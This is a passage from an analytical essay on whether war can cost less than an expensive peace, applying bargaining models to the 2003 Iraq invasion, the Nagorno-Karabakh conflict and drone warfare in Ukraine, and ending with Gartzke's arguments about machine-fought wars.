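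An outside enforcer would have solved this problem, but it would also have weakened the reason to fight. An authority that can make the loser of a battle hand over a province can usually also make the parties keep a negotiated treaty, so they can settle without fighting. The authority may still lack a way to decide who should get what, as English judges did before 1179. English kings could already enforce a verdict, and once they offered a jury to reach one, most tenants no longer wanted trial by battle.

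## Iraq from 1991 to 2003, when keeping the peace was expensive

Two states with no authority above them can avoid war by keeping armies, patrolling borders and imposing sanctions, but they have to pay for these every year. A war is a single large expense, and it may cost less in the long run if it ends the need for the yearly ones. This possibility is the most serious theoretical support for the argument that war can be efficient. The political scientist Andrew Coe thinks it explains why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, after twelve years of sanctions, air patrols and weapons inspections.

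### Models of costly peace

In Fearon's 1995 model only fighting destroys anything, so peace always leaves more to share than war. Coe (2012) drops that assumption in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*. He calls a peace costly when one or both sides take steps short of war that use up some of what they could otherwise enjoy. He predicts war when peace would leave less to share than fighting. Because he counts any peacetime losses that continue after a war as part of the losses from that war, his condition is the same as W + R < S.

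Robert Powell and other theorists had already seen that arming could have this effect. Coe wanted to show that it had caused real wars. He identifies three things that can make peace costly: arming; "imposition", in which an outsider punishes two parties until they settle on its terms; and "predation", in which one side takes tribute from the other and so discourages it from producing. He uses predation to explain the American War of Independence, arguing that the colonists fought because they expected Britain to take more and more from them.

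Outsiders often try to stop a war by making it more expensive to fight. His theory implies that if the war costs less than the peace would, they may succeed but leave both belligerents worse off, unless they also make the peace cheaper.

Costly peace does not fully explain war, because two states would be richer if both disarmed, and something must stop them from doing so. Coe accepts this and gives the familiar reasons, commitment problems and private information. In his view, these lead states to spend resources on protecting themselves, and they go to war only when it costs less than the other means of protection.

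Fearon's later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, explains how the spending can build on itself. In its model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other side, but a state can also use them to take territory and strengthen its demands in other disputes. The two states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, meaning roughly that each must still prefer peace to attacking.

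Arms spending can tighten this constraint. In a simplified example, two equally strong states each hold half of a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10), and an unarmed peace is worth 50. If each must spend 8 on arms over the long run, peace is worth only 42. If each must spend 12, peace is worth 38, and both do better by fighting, provided the winner can disarm afterwards. In Fearon's model, a state's spending on deterrence therefore gives it more reason to attack, so its rival must arm more too. This mechanism does not depend on uncertainty about whether the other state wants more territory, which is the standard explanation for arms competition.

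### Twelve years of containment

After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States left Saddam Hussein in power and tried to contain him. International sanctions restricted Iraq's trade, especially its oil sales. American troops stayed at bases in the region, and aircraft enforced no-fly zones over the north and south of Iraq to protect the Kurds and the Shia. Inspectors searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and when Iraq obstructed them, the United States sometimes bombed it.

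The sanctions badly hurt ordinary Iraqis. According to Coe, Iraq went through a long, deep depression and produced only about half as much oil as it had before the war over Kuwait. The government took much of what was left to pay for its army and to bribe foreigners to break the sanctions. Some of the suffering therefore resulted from Saddam's choices, but people around the world mostly blamed the sanctions and the country that insisted on them.

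American officials meant containment to be temporary. They expected Iraqi generals to overthrow Saddam and hoped the sanctions would encourage a coup. In Coe's model of imposition, sanctions can lead to a revolt if they are harsh enough. Suppose that sanctions do Iraq 30 units of harm, that rebels have a 20% chance of winning a civil war, and that a rebel victory would end the sanctions. A revolt then spares Iraqis 6 units of harm on average. If the fighting would do them 10 units of harm, more than the revolt would spare them, Saddam and the rebels can still strike a deal. If the sanctions do 60 units of harm instead, a revolt spares Iraqis 12 on average, which is more than the harm from fighting. If Saddam would also rather fight than meet the American demands, no deal can satisfy both him and the rebels.

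Such a revolt would meet the condition for an efficient war between the two Iraqi parties, but only because an outsider's sanctions harmed them while they stayed at peace. Any state powerful enough to punish two others for staying at peace could make a war between them efficient in this narrow sense. The revolt may well be wasteful if the outsider's losses count too, or if the outsider could lift the sanctions with little loss to itself.

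The policy did not produce the coup its designers wanted. Shia and Kurdish rebels rose up in 1991, but American officials let Saddam use helicopter gunships against the rebels because they feared that Iraq would break apart. By 1996 he had broken up or driven out every opposition group that the CIA supported inside Iraq. Containment then looked likely to continue as long as he lived.

### The present value of a yearly cost

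In *War in Iraq versus Containment*, a paper from early 2003, the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the cost of containment with that of an invasion. They estimated that containment cost the United States about $19 billion a year.

To convert this into a single sum in today's money, they assumed a real interest rate of 2%. They also assumed that in any year there was a 3% chance that Iraq would acquire a benign government, after which the United States could stop paying. Both reduce the weight of later years, and the total comes to roughly the yearly cost divided by the sum of the two rates:

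19 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 380.

A war would therefore save the United States money if it cost less than $380 billion and left nothing to pay for afterwards. If containment was assumed to be cheaper, that threshold fell to $258 billion. The three economists expected the war to cost $125 billion, which they considered a cautious estimate, so invasion looked cheaper than containment in both cases.

This threshold depends heavily on how long one expects the yearly payments to last. The same formula gives the following results for a cost of $19 billion a year and an interest rate of 2%.

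| Yearly chance that the need for containment ends | War saves money if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | $950 billion |
| 3% | $380 billion |
| 8% | $190 billion |
| 13% | $127 billion |

If the war would have cost $125 billion, containment was cheaper only if it had a better than 13% chance each year of becoming unnecessary. After more than a decade of failed plots against Saddam, few people could have been that hopeful. The economists made a reasonable assumption about how long he would last, but their estimate of the war's cost was the weak point in their comparison.

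### Coe's explanation of the invasion

In Coe's model of the dispute, the United States decides in each period whether to contain Iraq, and then either attacks or offers a settlement. If Iraq accepts the offer, it can still try to build a nuclear weapon, which would let it demand better terms later. Coe makes four assumptions:

1. If the United States left Iraq alone, Iraq would try to get the weapon and would not start a war in the meantime.
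2. The United States would rather fight than let Iraq pursue the weapon freely.
3. Without containment, Iraq would cheat on any promise to give up its programme, because inspectors would be unlikely to catch it in time.
4. Containment makes success so unlikely that Iraq can get no better terms than a war would give it.

Together they leave only two possible outcomes. The United States fights if war costs the two sides less in total than containment, and it contains Iraq if war costs more. Containment deals with both the commitment problem and the private information, but war begins when containment becomes too costly.

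Coe argues that keeping the peace grew more expensive throughout the 1990s. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, set up to relieve hunger in Iraq, let Saddam choose who bought his oil, and he rewarded companies from France, Russia and China. Those countries' governments became less willing to enforce the sanctions, and Iraq's neighbours smuggled freely. In 2001, George W. Bush's new administration proposed "smart sanctions", which would have let Iraq import most civilian goods while stopping the smuggling. It failed twice to get the plan through the Security Council, which in May 2002 adopted a weaker version without the measures against smuggling.

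The expected cost of war fell over the same years. Sanctions had weakened Iraq's army, while American forces had acquired more precise bombs and better information technology. The 2001 campaign in Afghanistan suggested that a fairly small force could overthrow a government. Many officials already wanted to remove Saddam, and Coe thinks the attacks of September 11 made the public willing to support them.

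Coe disputes the usual explanation for the war, that the United States did not know whether Iraq had forbidden weapons, because Saddam could have removed the uncertainty at any time by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. Some scholars think Saddam stayed ambiguous to deter Iran and enemies at home. Coe doubts that he would have accepted certain defeat by the United States to avoid a possible fight with someone much weaker. When American troops began to gather in the region, Saddam let the inspectors back in and cooperated more than he had in years, but the United States invaded anyway. Coe infers that the administration had already decided to stop paying for containment. He also thinks that an imminent shift in power cannot explain the war, because American intelligence agencies believed in 2002 that Iraq was still five to seven years from a nuclear weapon.

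This reply weakens the claim that the war was efficient. If the threat of invasion could open Iraq to inspectors, the United States may have had a cheaper settlement available than the one it was abandoning, such as strict inspections with fewer sanctions. That settlement would have had drawbacks, since troops cannot wait on a border indefinitely and Saddam might have stopped cooperating once they left. But if it was still cheaper overall, the $380 billion overstates S, because S is the cost of the cheapest settlement available and the $380 billion is the cost of the existing policy.

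Coe's evidence about the rising cost of containment is also weaker than the logic of his model. He uses historical accounts to judge whether each kind of cost rose or fell, and he relies heavily on a book by Kenneth Pollack, a prominent advocate of the war. Coe points out, however, that the policies Pollack describes were a matter of public record. There is no agreed way to measure diplomatic and political costs, and Coe says that his evidence is not conclusive.

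### Forecasts before the invasion

Some economists foresaw that the war might be very expensive. In *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq* (December 2002), Nordhaus estimated that it would cost the United States $100 billion over the following decade if it was short and fairly free of further conflict, and $1.9 trillion if it dragged on and occupation and reconstruction proved difficult.

The bad scenario could change the decision even if it was unlikely. If its probability was q, the expected cost of the war was 100 + 1,800q billion dollars, which exceeds the $380 billion estimate for containment when q is more than about 16%. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus included the war's effects on oil markets and the wider economy, and the containment estimate may not have covered the same things. But it suggests that an American official who saw even a one-in-five chance of a long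 and troubled occupation should have doubted that the war would save money.

When Davis, Murphy and Topel returned to the question in 2006, they used views that people held before the invasion to put the cost of war at $100 billion to $870 billion and that of containment at $300 billion to $700 billion, according to Coe. The ranges overlap too much to show which policy was cheaper. Coe takes them as a sign of how much experts disagreed and concludes that the beliefs of those in power mattered most. His theory may then explain why those officials chose war, but their confidence is not evidence that they were right.

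The estimates for containment also depended on how the economists treated unlikely disasters. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a blog post, praised the new paper as serious work but strongly doubted its assumption that an Iraq under Saddam raised the chance of a major terrorist attack by 4 percentage points in any year. Suppose that an attack would cost $100 billion. The assumption then adds $4 billion a year to the cost of leaving Saddam in place, or $80 billion in present value at the combined rate of 5%. According to Coe, American intelligence agencies thought it unlikely that Iraq would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, except perhaps if its survival was directly threatened. An invasion would threaten its survival, so some of this risk should have been counted in the cost of invading.

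The three economists also tried to count Iraqi welfare, and predicted that war would leave most Iraqis better off and more likely to survive than continued containment would. Given the poverty under sanctions and Saddam's record of killing his opponents, the forecast was not absurd in early 2003, but it depended on what would happen after he fell.

### What the war cost

American forces took Baghdad within three weeks, which fitted the expectation that better technology had made this kind of fighting cheap, but an insurgency and a civil war followed.

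By the end of 2005 the United States had spent $251 billion on combat and support operations in Iraq, according to *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War* (Bilmes and Stiglitz, 2006). The same money would have paid for thirteen more years of containment at $19 billion a year. Congressional Budget Office projections implied that direct costs would eventually reach about $500 billion, and Bilmes and Stiglitz argued that even this greatly understated the full cost. *cost of iraq war* (2006), a blogger's survey of the estimates, puts their total at more than $1 trillion and reports that another economist, Scott Wallsten, expected about the same. Neither study subtracted any benefits of the war. Davis, Murphy and Topel had by then raised their own estimate from $125 billion to between $410 billion and $630 billion.

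American troops stayed until 2011. Nearly 4,500 of them had died by then, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently. The prediction that war would save Iraqi lives now looks much weaker, though nobody can know how many people would have died under Saddam or in a later struggle to replace him.

The forecasts were wrong mainly about what would remain to be done after victory. In Coe's model of Iraq, a war ends the game because a victorious United States can govern the country itself or install leaders who share its preferences. His general theory allows for costs that remain after a war, but his model of Iraq doesn't include an insurgency. The invasion settled the original dispute by removing Saddam, which ended the need for sanctions and no-fly zones. But it also destroyed the government that had kept order in Iraq, so the United States had to keep order itself. More precise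 weapons had made it easier to defeat an army, but not much easier to govern a hostile population. In the notation used here, W was fairly low, as the planners expected, but R was larger than they had allowed for.

Better forecasting by economists or AI systems would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because leaders who have already chosen a policy have a reason to prefer the scenario that makes it look cheap. Nordhaus had described a long and expensive occupation before the invasion. Coe writes that the administration silenced officials who warned of high costs while it was building public support for the war.

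They may also find it easier to accept costs that fall on other people. Before the war, some observers worried that Iraq could become a training ground for terrorists. Coe notes that others saw a possible net benefit, because terrorists would gather far from the United States, where American forces could kill or capture them. Any such benefit to Americans came with harm to Iraqis. The range of $100 billion to $1.9 trillion in Nordhaus's study covers only the United States, so it is not enough to show whether the war met Coe's condition, which depends on the combined costs to both sides.

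### Whether containment would have lasted

Defenders of the war can reply that containment in its old form was no longer possible in 2003. The sanctions were failing, the inspectors had been out of the country from 1998 to 2002, and the Security Council was divided. Evidence found after the invasion partly supports this. Iraq had temporarily given up its weapons programmes, hoping to get the sanctions lifted, and Coe believes it would have resumed them if containment had ended. Marginal Revolution adds that Iraq might eventually have fallen into civil war even if the United States had not invaded.

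Coe thinks the United States could still have contained Iraq, but that it would have cost much more, because the United States would have had to enforce the restrictions with little help and compensate Iraq's neighbours for the illegal trade they gave up. The compensation would have been a real expense for the American government, but mostly a transfer to its recipients. Containment therefore looks worse if we count only the United States and Iraq than if we include the neighbours.

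Whether the war was cheaper than containment depends on how much the cost of containment would have risen. At the combined rate of 5%, a war with direct costs of $500 billion breaks even if containment costs $25 billion a year, about a third more than the original estimate. An increase of that size is plausible, because the policy had lost most of its foreign support. A war that costs $1 trillion breaks even only if containment costs $50 billion a year, more than two and a half times the estimate. Neither threshold includes Iraqi deaths. A civil war after Saddam's natural death might have killed as many people, but the United States could have chosen whether to send an army.

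## Nagorno-Karabakh from 1994 to 2025

In Iraq, a quick victory led to a long and expensive occupation, but Azerbaijan's victory in Nagorno-Karabakh did not. Armenian forces had held this mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders since the early 1990s, and mediators had tried for a generation to negotiate its future. In 2020 Azerbaijan took back much of the disputed land in 44 days with the help of armed drones, and in 2023 it took the rest in one day. Nearly all the Armenians who lived there then left.

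Nagorno-Karabakh is probably the recent conflict that best fits the argument that fighting can be more efficient than settling. Talks had gone on for decades, the fighting was short, and two years after it ended Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty.

### A ceasefire without a settlement

The conflict began in 1988, when the Armenian majority in Nagorno-Karabakh, an autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan, campaigned to join Soviet Armenia. It became a full-scale war as the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Armenians won. According to International Crisis Group's *Nagorno-Karabakh* (2005), they ended up controlling 11,722 square kilometres of Azerbaijan, including all or part of seven districts around Karabakh. The violence displaced about 724,000 Azerbaijanis and Kurds from Armenia, Karabakh and these districts, and also drove Armenians out of Azerbaijan.

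A ceasefire in May 1994 stopped the war but did not decide who owned Karabakh. Remler, a retired American diplomat who had worked on the talks, writes in his history of them, *Chained to the Caucasus* (2016), that the two sides signed when neither could supply its army well enough to continue. Russia wanted to send peacekeepers, but Azerbaijan refused, so the armies stayed where they were. In 2005 International Crisis Group estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers were on or near the front line. Azerbaijani sources estimated that about 2,000 people had died in ceasefire violations by then.

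The Minsk Group, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (then under another name) had set up in 1992 to prepare a peace conference that never met, mediated the dispute. From 1997 Russia, France and the United States led the group jointly. They drafted proposals and carried them between the capitals, but offered few rewards for agreeing and few penalties for refusing. The following sequence comes from *A recap of the 7 plans proposed for the settlement*, by the Armenian news outlet CivilNet, and Remler's history.

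| Proposal | Main terms | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step plan, 1997 | Armenian forces leave most of the occupied districts, peacekeepers arrive, and talks on Karabakh's status come later | Karabakh's leaders refused, and their allies forced out the Armenian president who had accepted |
| "Common state", 1998 | Karabakh and Azerbaijan form one state without a clear hierarchy | Azerbaijan refused |
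| Land swap, 1999 | Armenia gets Karabakh, and Azerbaijan gets a strip of southern Armenia | Gunmen killed senior Armenian politicians, and Armenia's president withdrew |
| Key West, 2001 | Armenia gets Karabakh, and Azerbaijan gets only transit across southern Armenia | Azerbaijan's president refused |
| Madrid and Kazan, 2007–2011 | Phased withdrawal, interim self-government, and a later vote on Karabakh's status | The presidents never agreed on the terms |
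| Lavrov plan, 2015 | Phased withdrawal and Russian peacekeepers, with no guarantee of a vote | Armenia refused in 2016 and again in 2020 |

The accounts disagree about who was to blame. CivilNet reports that Azerbaijan's president, Heydar Aliyev, accepted the Key West terms and backed out when he met opposition at home. *OSCE Minsk Group* (Remler, Giragosian and colleagues, 2020) says he rejected the plan during the talks because the mediators had removed the land Azerbaijan was to receive. CivilNet also reports that Armenia was ready to sign at Kazan, while *OSCE Minsk Group* cites Russian press reports that both sides had changed their positions several times.

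### Why two accepted deals failed

Some of the obstacles were procedural. Azerbaijan regarded Armenia as the occupier and would not negotiate with Karabakh's own Armenian leaders, but Armenia insisted that no agreement could last unless those leaders signed it. The two sides also disagreed about what should come first. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the Armenians would not discuss withdrawal until Karabakh was recognized as an independent state, and Azerbaijan would not discuss anything else until the Armenians withdrew.

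The leaders got round obstacles of this kind quickly when they wanted to, whereas the argument for efficient war assumes that such obstacles are hard to overcome. Between April and October 1999, Aliyev and the Armenian president, Robert Kocharyan, met five times and worked out the land swap by themselves. They did not tell their foreign ministers, who went on discussing the mediators' last proposal. Two years earlier, Aliyev and Levon Ter-Petrosyan, Kocharyan's predecessor, had accepted the main points of the step-by-step plan within weeks of receiving it.

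The 1997 plan would have let about half a million displaced Azerbaijanis go home, while peacekeepers protected Karabakh until the parties agreed on its status. RFE/RL (1997) reported that October that Karabakh's leaders had rejected it on security grounds. According to Oxbridge Partners' *Nagorno Karabakh*, they feared that once they gave up the surrounding districts, they would never be able to settle their status. This was a commitment problem because the districts were the Armenians' main bargaining chip and a military buffer, and Azerbaijan could not prove that it would still offer acceptable terms after getting them back.

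Ter-Petrosyan also worried about the future, but he wanted to trade land for security before Azerbaijan could use its oil money to build up its military. His defence minister withdrew his support over the plan, and Ter-Petrosyan resigned in February 1998 rather than risk an armed coup.

The land swap failed after an attack on the Armenian parliament. On 27 October 1999, shortly after the presidents had hinted in public that they were close to a deal, gunmen stormed the building and killed the prime minister, the speaker and several others. Kocharyan then told the mediators he could no longer support the agreement.

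Remler thinks the talks failed mainly because leaders feared they would not survive a compromise. They had promised their people total victory, so any concession looked like treason. Heydar Aliyev was secure enough to take the risk, but his son Ilham, who succeeded him in 2003, was not. The presidents kept meeting for years afterwards, in what a Russian negotiator called a "simulacrum of negotiations".

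Distrust and unwillingness to concede are hard to separate here, because people who expect the other side to cheat will also punish a leader who makes concessions to it. Procedure seems to have mattered least, since faster drafting would not have saved either accepted deal.

It is harder to say how much effort it would have taken to overcome the opposition. Remler recommends that leaders spend years preparing the public and that outside powers share the blame for concessions. He points to Northern Ireland, where years of talks, many of them secret, led to the 1998 peace agreement without a large military operation. In Cyprus, a similar effort produced a detailed plan, but the leaders of both communities campaigned against it, and it failed at a referendum in 2004. A settlement in Karabakh might therefore have required a peacekeeping mission and a decade of diplomacy, and the effort could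 still have failed.

### Oil money and an outdated division

Oil revenue changed the military balance much as Ter-Petrosyan had feared. International Crisis Group reported that Azerbaijan's military budget rose from $135 million in 2003 to $300 million in 2005. The government planned to spend $600 million on the military in 2006, equal to 60% of Armenia's state budget for that year.

The bargaining model shows why this was dangerous. Suppose the disputed land is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the existing division gives Azerbaijan 20. If Azerbaijan has a 25% chance of winning everything, war is worth 15 to it, so it prefers the existing division. If oil money raises that chance to 75%, war is worth 65 to Azerbaijan and 15 to the Armenians. Both would still prefer any division that gave Azerbaijan between 65 and 85 to war, but the Armenians would have to hand over land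 worth at least 45 without a fight.

No Armenian government did so. Possible explanations are fear of the public and overconfidence. Remler and colleagues write that Armenia and Karabakh ignored Azerbaijan's military improvements for many years. The four days of fighting in April 2016, which de Waal (2016) recounts in *Prisoners of the Caucasus*, had been a warning. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, turned down the Lavrov plan in April 2020, five months before the war. The National Interest's *Is 2020 Azerbaijan and Armenia’s Favored Year for War?*, written during the first clashes, used bargaining theory to argue that the timing of a war depends on how optimistic each side is about the result. If the Armenians overestimated their chances, they would have seen no reason to give up half of what they held.

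### What the drones did

Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Its best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that watches the ground with cameras and carries small guided bombs. It also used loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator or a sensor finds a target, then dive into it and explode. People flew the TB2s by remote control, so the war is better evidence about cheap precision weapons than about AI.

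Drones found the Armenian forces' air defences, guns and supply lines, and could then attack many of these targets themselves. 19FortyFive (2022) suggests that this was the first high-intensity war in which drones played a decisive tactical role. Remler and colleagues also believe the TB2 drone tipped the balance.

Other analysts are more cautious about how much the drones explain. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* also describes heavy use of rocket artillery and ballistic missiles, some of them old Soviet designs. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* attributes the changed balance to a range of new weapons that Azerbaijan used within a coherent plan. Oxford Analytica's *Karabakh 'drone war' important but not seismic shift* takes a similar view. Watling (2021), in *Nagorno-Karabakh*, thinks the war highlighted changes in how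 viable force is as a tool of policy, but warns against extrapolating from it too far. One side had a large advantage in these weapons, and a war in which both sides have them may go very differently.

Diplomacy also helped Azerbaijan. Turkey stationed F-16 fighters there, and although they did little fighting, their presence was a warning to Russia that the war could spread. Russia had a defence treaty with Armenia, but said the treaty applied only to attacks on Armenia itself. In mid-October Russia proposed freezing the fighting, returning five districts to Azerbaijan and sending in Russian peacekeepers. Ilham Aliyev did not reply. His army was already close to taking those districts by force, and a peacekeeping mission could have preserved Armenian rule in Karabakh for another generation.

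On 7 November the Azerbaijani army took Shusha, a mountain town from which it could shell Karabakh's capital, Stepanakert, and cut the city's road to Armenia. A Russian-brokered truce took effect three days later. Azerbaijan had regained the surrounding districts and part of Karabakh, but had to accept about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers, a presence it had refused for 25 years. By official counts, the war killed nearly 3,000 Azerbaijani soldiers and nearly 4,000 on the Armenian side.

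### The blockade and the one-day offensive

The truce left Karabakh's status open and its remaining Armenians dependent on a single road. *An analysis of the November 9 ceasefire agreement and its implementation* treats the agreement as a commitment problem and starts from media reports that the parties were not keeping to it by September 2021. Russian peacekeepers were supposed to guarantee free passage on the road. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Armenian prime minister proposes new constitution in bid for peace with Azerbaijan* (2026), Azerbaijan began blocking the road in late 2022, alleging that Armenians used it to move weapons and smuggle minerals, and the Russians did not intervene.

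Food and medicine ran short for months. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked again, and the Karabakh authorities surrendered after one day. The fighting killed roughly 200 soldiers on each side. Azerbaijan promised to respect the rights of the Armenian residents, but most of the 120,000 fled to Armenia.

This offensive lasted only one day because Azerbaijan had already taken the high ground in the 2020 war and the blockade had worn the population down. A full account of what it took to gain Karabakh by force therefore includes the war and the blockade as well as the offensive.

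### Cheap for one government

For Azerbaijan's government, the main obstacle to a settlement was that the Armenians would not leave and Aliyev could not safely offer them much in return. The 2007 principles would have required him to accept a vote on Karabakh's status, though he told Russian television that the vote might take place in a hundred years or never. The fighting killed about 3,000 of his country's soldiers, cost a great deal of money, and for a time brought Russian troops onto Azerbaijani soil. But he regained all the land without granting a vote or autonomy. A leader who considered only these gains and losses could reasonably have judged the losses small relative to the gains.

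Azerbaijan gained the land that the Armenians lost, so for the two states together the land cancels out and only the waste remains. If the 2005 estimate of 2,000 deaths under the ceasefire covered both sides, violations were killing about 180 people a year. At that rate, they would have taken about 37 years to kill as many people as the 2020 war killed soldiers. Judged by deaths alone, war was the better choice only if violations would otherwise have continued at that rate for several more decades.

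The financial costs are harder to compare, because Azerbaijan had spent money preparing for the war for years before it began. At the 5% discount rate used for Iraq, a military budget of $600 million a year has a present value of $12 billion. If even half of that was for Karabakh, a war that let Azerbaijan stop that spending could have saved it $6 billion, and Armenia might have saved something too. But neither country can safely cut its military spending by much until it trusts the peace.

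The war looks much worse when compared with the deals proposed in 1997 and 1999. Either deal would have needed monitors and guarantees, and the first would also have needed peacekeepers, but these would almost certainly have been a smaller burden than the loss of 7,000 lives. The strongest argument for the war is that neither deal was really available, since one president lost his office over the first and gunmen killed the politicians who might have carried out the second. This is a serious argument about 1999 but a weaker one about the next two decades, when leaders on both sides mostly told their people that they need not compromise.

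A comparison between Armenia and Azerbaijan can easily leave out the Karabakh Armenians. Azerbaijan regarded their home as its own territory but did not accept their leaders as negotiators, and Armenia could not protect them. Any full count of losses and gains should include the homes, land and livelihoods they lost. It should also include the gains of displaced Azerbaijanis who can now return, although the 1997 plan would have let many of them go back a generation earlier.

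### Settling a dispute or removing a party to it

Events after 2023 seem to support the claim that fighting clears the way for a settlement. On 8 August 2025 Aliyev, Pashinyan and President Trump signed a joint declaration in Washington, and the two foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty. The Minsk Group closed that September at both countries' request. Freight now reaches Armenia through Azerbaijan, 105,000 tonnes of it since November 2025 according to Daily Sabah's *Armenia takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan*. The two governments are also planning a road and railway across southern Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the rest. The land swap proposed in 1999 would have joined the two parts by giving Azerbaijan the territory between them.

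But the two states stopped needing the consent of Karabakh's Armenians because Azerbaijan defeated their government and they left. The war did not make them willing to accept a deal they had previously refused. It reduced R, the settlement cost that remains after a war, but did so by adding the losses of about 120,000 people to W. If people are left out of the calculation once they have gone, almost any war that drives out everyone who objects to a settlement will look efficient.

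Driving people out does not reliably end a dispute either. The Armenians drove the Azerbaijani population out of Karabakh and the surrounding districts in the early 1990s, which gave Azerbaijan a reason to spend the next quarter-century preparing to take the land back. An important difference now is that Armenia's government has given up its claim, though it is unclear whether later governments will do the same.

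The treaty also remains unsigned. Azerbaijan objects that the preamble of Armenia's constitution refers to a 1990 declaration that called for union with Karabakh. Its foreign minister said in July 2026 that Azerbaijan could sign the day after Armenia removed the claim (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*). Aliyev warned of a "fragile peace", while Pashinyan spoke of resolving the matter by 2031 (Azadlıq Radiosu, *Paşinyan vaxt qazanmaq üçün referendumu indiki hakimiyyət müddətinin sonuna saxlayacaq*). Turkey, Azerbaijan's ally, says it will keep its border with Armenia closed until Armenia and Azerbaijan reach a final agreement.

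After two wars and the flight of almost an entire population, the final settlement still depends on a vote in Armenia's parliament. On 23 November 2026 Pashinyan published a draft constitution without the disputed reference and promised to resign if voters rejected it. He first needs two-thirds of parliament to call a referendum, and his party's 64 of the 105 seats are six too few. *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan* (Papachristou, 2026) reports that the opposition has already refused to help.

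## Cheap drones and the cost of the war in Ukraine

In 2020 Azerbaijan had far better drones than its opponent, and it won in 44 days. In Ukraine both armies fly enormous numbers of drones, and the full-scale war that Russia started in February 2022 was nearly five years old by December 2026. If cheaper weapons made wars cheaper, this war should show some sign of it.

The cost of fighting includes both the weapons used and what they destroy. Suppose an army used to fire $5,000 worth of shells to destroy a truck and cargo worth $100,000, and can now do it with a $500 drone. The two sides' combined loss per truck falls by about 4%, from $105,000 to $100,500. But if the army spends the same $5,000 on ten drones and destroys ten trucks, the combined loss rises to just over $1 million. Cheaper weapons therefore reduce the cost of a war only if armies do not use the savings to destroy more, or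 if the war ends sooner.

### What a machine can show an enemy

Wars often end because both sides have learned from the fighting what more of it would bring. The political scientist Erik Gartzke distinguishes between learning about capability, meaning who would win, and learning about resolve, meaning how much loss each side would accept to get what it wants. A battle between two robot armies shows whose robots are better but reveals little about resolve, because neither side has risked the lives it values most. In 2019, he predicted that if machines reduced the losses from fighting, conflict would become "more frequent, but less definitive".

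He expected the first such wars to be one-sided, with machines fighting people, and he counted American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples. A state that risks no soldiers can use force more often and over smaller stakes. Its enemy has reason to avoid open battle, prolong the war and attack civilians, hoping that a few deaths will make the stronger state give up. In Somalia in 1993, a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans, and President Clinton withdrew American troops.

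Being able to strike without losses does not guarantee that an enemy will obey. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq for weeks in 1991, but Saddam Hussein did not give up Kuwait until ground troops attacked.

Gartzke also describes ways machines could reduce fighting or its aftermath. A weaker side that knows it would lose, and that cannot or will not attack civilians, may give in without a war. Robots could also patrol occupied territory, which has always required many soldiers. Occupying Iraq made an initially cheap victory expensive, so such robots might lower R, the settlement cost that remains after a war. But they would not remove people's reasons to resist. By Gartzke's reasoning, insurgents with no soldiers to shoot at would try to attack the occupier's civilians instead.

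Machines might also let a leader avoid legal limits on going to war. The War Powers Resolution, an American law of 1973, requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs*, a 2019 essay from FPRI, suggests that a president who sent only robots might not have to involve Congress at all. Terrorist groups would then have more reason to attack American tourists, students and embassy staff, which would give the president grounds to continue, so the conflict might never end. The essay is speculative, but it identifies a real gap in the law, which assumes that going to war means sending people.

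People have hoped before that a new weapon would make war less terrible. According to Gartzke, a physician horrified by the American Civil War invented the Gatling gun, an early machine gun. Samuel Cohen, who developed the neutron bomb, called it the most moral weapon ever invented because its radiation would kill soldiers without flattening the cities around them. American officials adopted the bomb reluctantly, partly because they feared using it would trigger a wider nuclear exchange. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War with heavy bombers they hoped would spare them another trench war. When crews could not hit military targets accurately, their governments turned to bombing whole cities.

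Modern drones are far more accurate, so that failure need not happen again. But Gartzke worries that if soldiers stay out of reach and losing machines does not hurt a government enough to make it concede, its enemy will have a motive to attack civilians, and an accurate weapon can hit an apartment block as easily as a barracks.

### Wars between machines, and wars inside a computer

Gartzke doubts a war fought only by machines would settle much, even though it might kill nobody. The loser could refuse the winner's terms and build more robots, and no authority could enforce the result as a sheriff could after a trial by battle. If the two sides still had to negotiate a full settlement afterwards, even a very cheap war would only add to their costs.

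The victor could try to remove the loser's ability to resist. Gartzke expects victors to seize or destroy industry instead of taking land, because a robot army depends more on factories than on recruits. If robots also ran the factories, this might in principle kill nobody. It would still ruin much of the loser's wealth, and a government that had lost its factories could still refuse the victor's demands. Gartzke thinks a contest between machines can settle only disputes that the loser does not care about very much. But the sides should find those disputes easy to settle without fighting, because each can estimate what the other's machines are worth and how much the other can bear to lose.

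A simulated war would go one step further. In "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, two planets have replaced bombing with a computer model, so their buildings survive. The computer calculates which citizens each imaginary attack would have killed, and those citizens walk into booths that disintegrate them.

Gartzke points out that such a war could settle a contest of resolve, since the deaths are real and one planet will eventually refuse to bear any more. But it cannot show which planet would win a real war, because it replaces their forces with assumptions about them. Each planet would also gain by cheating, for instance by hiding its citizens or breaking into the computer. They would also have to agree on the model's assumptions, which determine who dies. He argues that they might well fight a real war over those assumptions, and that if they could agree, they would already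 know the likely result and could skip the simulation.

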